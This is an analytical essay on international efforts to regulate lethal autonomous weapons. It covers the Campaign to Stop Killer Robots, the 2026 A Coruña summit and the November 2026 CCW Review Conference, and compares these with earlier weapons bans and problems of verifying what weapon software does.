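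Russia told other governments in 2023 that its defence ministry had adopted a policy on weapons with AI in 2022. Russia accepted the principle of human control but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. A state might then count a general's choice of area and launch time as enough control.

Outsiders can check a little in Russia's case, because Ukrainian engineers take apart the Russian drones that crash in Ukraine. Investigators examined the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in this way. Wreckage can show what a drone could do, but not what orders the crew had or whether an official in Moscow reviewed the design. China has not fought a war with such weapons, so outsiders have no comparable wreckage to study.

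Neither country publishes audits like GAO's. Russian readers can learn about the shortcomings of American weapons projects from AiF and about American plans for fully autonomous systems from Life.ru, but American readers can find nothing similar about Russian projects or plans. American openness lets Congress correct mistakes, but it may also give Russian officials a reason to speed up, which the Pentagon could then cite as a reason to do the same.

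American intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public does and may be right that China and Russia are catching up, but secret estimates can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. Satellite photographs can also show how many drones are on the ground, but not whether the drones' software makes them wait for a person.

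## 2014 to 2026: the attempt to bind all states at once

A treaty that limited every country's autonomous weapons would give each government less reason to fear falling behind, so efforts to write one test the structural explanation. If governments neglect long-run risks mainly because they fear their rivals, they should welcome a rule that binds those rivals too. In the invented example of two states fielding a weapon early, both did better under such an agreement.

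A government that feels trapped in a competition might still refuse to sign a treaty, but it would presumably raise concerns about cheating, ask for inspections, or insist that its rivals join first. A government that expects to win the competition, or that thinks the weapons do more good than harm, would refuse even if it trusted everyone else. The reasons governments give for refusing are therefore evidence about why they build the weapons, although diplomats do not always give their real reasons.

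### The campaign for a ban

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. A few weeks later Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked countries to stop developing autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. The parties to the CCW took up the subject, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before governments set up the formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

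In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter that thousands of AI researchers signed, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They warned that autonomous weapons would become cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators, and that countries risking fewer of their own soldiers would go to war more readily. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would still have allowed guns that shoot down missiles.

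People who understood the technology had therefore warned governments in Geneva about several long-run consequences before most of today's weapons existed. This counts against the simplest foresight explanation, that nobody had told them. The governments may still have doubted the warnings, as the Russian ambassador said he did in 2017.

A complete ban never had majority support among governments in these years. Meduza (2018) reported that only 26 of the 88 participants in the 2018 talks supported one. France and Germany instead suggested a political declaration on the importance of human control. Russia was willing to accept that, but the proposal also failed.

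By the CCW's Review Conference in December 2021, supporters of new rules had moved towards banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Ten states, including Argentina and the Philippines, wanted to prohibit weapons that were fully autonomous, targeted people, or behaved in ways users could not predict well enough, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). For the first time, a majority of the treaty's 125 members wanted some curbs (The Indian Express, *Killer robots aren’t science fiction. A push to ban them is growing*, 2021). The United States, Russia and India opposed a new treaty. The American delegation said that a non-binding text would do more to clarify what the law already required, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The conference sent the subject back to the experts, and the Swiss delegation complained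 that some countries had abused the consensus rule.

### The summit in A Coruña

Some governments also tried voluntary promises. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 of them signed a declaration of 20 principles, which included testing, clear chains of command and human responsibility for weapons. The United States and China did not sign, though the United States had endorsed the statements from earlier summits in 2023 and 2024.

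Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, gave almost exactly the structural explanation when he told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

But the declaration had no legal force. A country that signed could have ignored it if a rival pulled ahead, so fear of falling behind was a rather poor reason not to sign. Delegates also said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to commit themselves. Signing was weak evidence that a country would accept binding rules, since Britain and South Korea signed in February and resisted such rules in November.

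### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and other elements of a possible agreement. The next Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do with these elements.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding treaty within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to Khaama Press, which cited Reuters. In a UN General Assembly committee the previous month, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations, the ICRC said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The General Assembly, unlike the CCW, can decide by majority.

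Russia had signalled its objections at a preparatory meeting in September, when its delegate complained that observers had been making "accusatory, politicized statements" against member states since 2022 and said that they had no automatic right to speak. He let them take part in that meeting on the condition that it set no precedent (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript). On the first day in November, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue informally. On Thursday it demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

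Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian account that quotes diplomats who thought Russia was acting in bad faith but said the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. On the final day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair because the conference had shut several non-member countries out of the negotiations.

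The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), one delegate called this "just kicking the can down the road". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on earlier weapons bans, told the Guardian that countries could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The American delegation had explained in September that the experts had run out of time to settle how existing law applied to these weapons, and when a state should review a weapon it had modified. It asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings each year and separate groups for technical questions. These problems are real, but they don't explain why the result had to be optional.

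Comparing the governments' own September statements, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, with reports from November helps show where each government stood. The November column relies on the Guardian, KPBS, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Politico.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Saw no convincing case for new restrictions | Blocked formal negotiations all week |
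| United States | Wanted several years and more meetings | Proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines |
| China | Supported developing rules, under a mandate acceptable to all | Was willing to consider a new protocol |
| France | Was open to negotiations but would accept less | Wanted a "hybrid" of binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | Wanted work on a "meaningful instrument" | Preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol |
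| United Kingdom | Wanted a new mandate with broad support | Resisted binding rules |

Israel also opposed the treaty proposal, along with the United States and Russia. Japan, South Korea and Türkiye resisted binding rules.

The reports disagree most about France and Germany. Before the conference, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Afterwards, the Guardian listed both among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. According to a November 2025 working paper published by the United Nations (2025), France and Germany had joined more than 40 states in a statement that called for moving towards negotiations. This probably explains the confusion, because a country can negotiate an agreement without promising to make it binding.

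China's willingness may also mean less than it seems. In a 2018 paper, China defined the weapons in question as ones that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started and that could learn to exceed people's expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban on that basis would require China to give up very little and would not cover most of the drones in its parades.

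At 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise. Over the next two years, countries will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under the laws of war. The expert group is to report in 2028 and may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. According to Stanciuc, the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving without an agreement.

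Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the group was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. The new mandate covers the instrument itself rather than just its elements, which is some progress. But the consensus rule that stopped a treaty this time still applies, so any of the 128 parties can block the result in 2028.

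### The case against a treaty

Russia's delegate argued in September that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons with AI. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians, require commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and apply regardless of the weapon used. If they are sufficient, a new treaty would add nothing of substance.

Governments disagree about what existing law requires. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, many states wanted the text to call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but Israel, Russia and the United States objected, and the Americans said that the laws of war contained no such requirement. If the Americans were right, requiring that kind of control would take a new rule. The laws of war also deal mainly with how armies fight. They do not stop a government from building weapons that its rivals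 will copy, and they barely cover a police force's use of armed drones at home.

Opponents used to argue that autonomous weapons could not be regulated because nobody could define them. That argument became much weaker in September, when every party accepted a description and the United States praised it as clear and flexible. India still worries that rules written now could hold back useful research or stigmatise fast-changing technology. This concern is reasonable, since a treaty is hard to amend and a badly worded one could forbid a safer weapon. But if governments wait until the technology has settled, they will be asking armies to give up weapons they already own.

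The most serious argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons might protect civilians. Russia said that they could greatly reduce the harm of war, and in 2021 the United States listed precision among their benefits, as Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* reported. A weapon that recognises a tank may well do less damage than shelling the whole field. But precision only helps if the weapon or its user has picked the right target and the user wants to spare everyone else. According to KPBS, the UN attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, which people still control. The argument is good against banning every autonomous weapon, which most supporters of a treaty no longer propose. It is weaker against banning unpredictable ones, because a weapon is not usefully precise if its user cannot foresee what it will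 hit.

Taken at face value, these arguments fit a government that thinks the weapons are useful and more rules are unnecessary better than one trapped in a race it would rather leave. India came closer to describing such a race when it asked others to remember that countries "inhabit different security realities". So did Singapore, which said it hoped for binding rules eventually, but that a treaty without the states most capable of building the weapons would hardly be effective. An agreement that included the great powers might change these two countries' decisions.

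### Weapons that states have given up

Governments have banned weapons before, and three bans from recent decades show how much depends on what armies lose.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1995, within the CCW | 1997, outside it | 2008, outside it |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | None joined |
| Use before the ban | Hardly any | Very common | Common |

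Campaigners would most like to repeat the ban on blinding lasers, because rival states agreed on it by consensus before the weapon had spread. The Pentagon had opposed a ban but changed its policy in September 1995, weeks before states adopted the rule. A Chinese company was already offering for sale a portable laser that could damage eyes, and others might use such lasers to blind American soldiers. The United States and China both gave up a real weapon, but neither had built its plans around it. The rule also prohibited only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

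The CCW's consensus rule failed to produce a landmine ban. In 1996 members agreed only to tighten restrictions, and Canada invited willing countries to write a full ban outside the CCW. They finished in 14 months, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Mines had been maiming farmers and children for years after wars ended, so campaigners had plenty of evidence and did not need to predict anything. The United States stayed out but gradually stopped laying the mines and reduced its stocks, which suggests that a treaty can influence countries that reject it. That influence has limits, since the United States gave anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

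In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The harm mines do to civilians was as well known as when the five countries joined, but the threat from Russia had grown. This is unusually good evidence for the structural explanation, since a change in rivalry was enough to change the decision. The five governments weren't necessarily wrong, because a small country beside a large hostile one may reasonably decide that mines are worth the danger to its own farmers.

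Norway led the campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many don't explode on landing and are left to kill civilians later, as happened in Lebanon after the 2006 war. When the CCW again failed to agree on negotiations, Norway and its partners wrote a treaty in about 15 months. It exempts shells and bombs with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition can detect and attack a single target and disables itself if it fails. Negotiators who cared about civilians thus permitted a weapon that searches for its own target, because they expected it to do less damage than the alternative. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons could fairly cite this exception, but it came with detailed technical conditions, which supporters of regulation also want.

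Docherty's estimate of 15 months matches both treaties. But negotiators could move that quickly because the countries with the strongest objections did not take part. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way might persuade many countries to hold back, and might eventually embarrass some of the others. It would leave the United States, Russia and China free to compete, so it could not remove the cause given in the structural explanation.

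Governments that want binding rules disagree about whether to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa warned against it in September. Russia, which can veto any decision in the CCW, also called other forums counterproductive.

### Checking what software does

Arms control often works without thorough inspections. The laser ban has no inspectors, and the landmine treaty relies mostly on governments' own reports and on private groups that look for mines and victims. These methods are adequate when cheating brings little advantage or leaves a lot of evidence. Otherwise they can fail badly, as they did when the Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

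Inspectors can check hardware by taking samples. Suppose that a country owns 100,000 drones and that 1 percent of them contain a forbidden part. If inspectors examine 300 drones at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 percent.

This method fails for software because engineers can remove a forbidden program before the inspectors arrive and install it on every drone after they leave. The permitted and forbidden versions may also differ by only one setting. Armies would be reluctant to show anyone the code, since an enemy who studied it could learn how to fool the weapon.

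Alexander Kmentt, a senior Austrian disarmament official, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the classical approach to arms control did not work for autonomous weapons because they were a combination of civilian and military technologies, not a single weapon. He suggested that states might have to rely on existing export controls and laws of war. Austria was later one of the seven states that proposed a treaty, so he evidently did not think the difficulty made rules pointless.

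It may be easier to check what a weapon has done than what it could do. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code calculated from it. If the army was later accused of letting a machine choose the target, it could release the record, and anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had altered it. An army could still stage a false record at the time of the attack, or leave an attack out of the system. But a government that had obeyed the rules could prove it without revealing its software.

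Verification is therefore a serious obstacle to a treaty, though it may not be what stopped this one. In the September meeting, neither Russia nor the United States mentioned cheating or asked for inspections. The Americans did suggest that states voluntarily share how they apply the law, to build confidence. They may have seen no point in discussing inspections for a treaty they did not want, or they may not have wanted anyone to inspect their own weapons.

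Records like those Gubrud and Altmann proposed would depend on traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something. Earlier drafts of the experts' text had included traceability, but Brazil's delegate complained in September that the final version did not. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. A government worried mainly that its rivals would cheat would have had good reason to keep traceability in the text.
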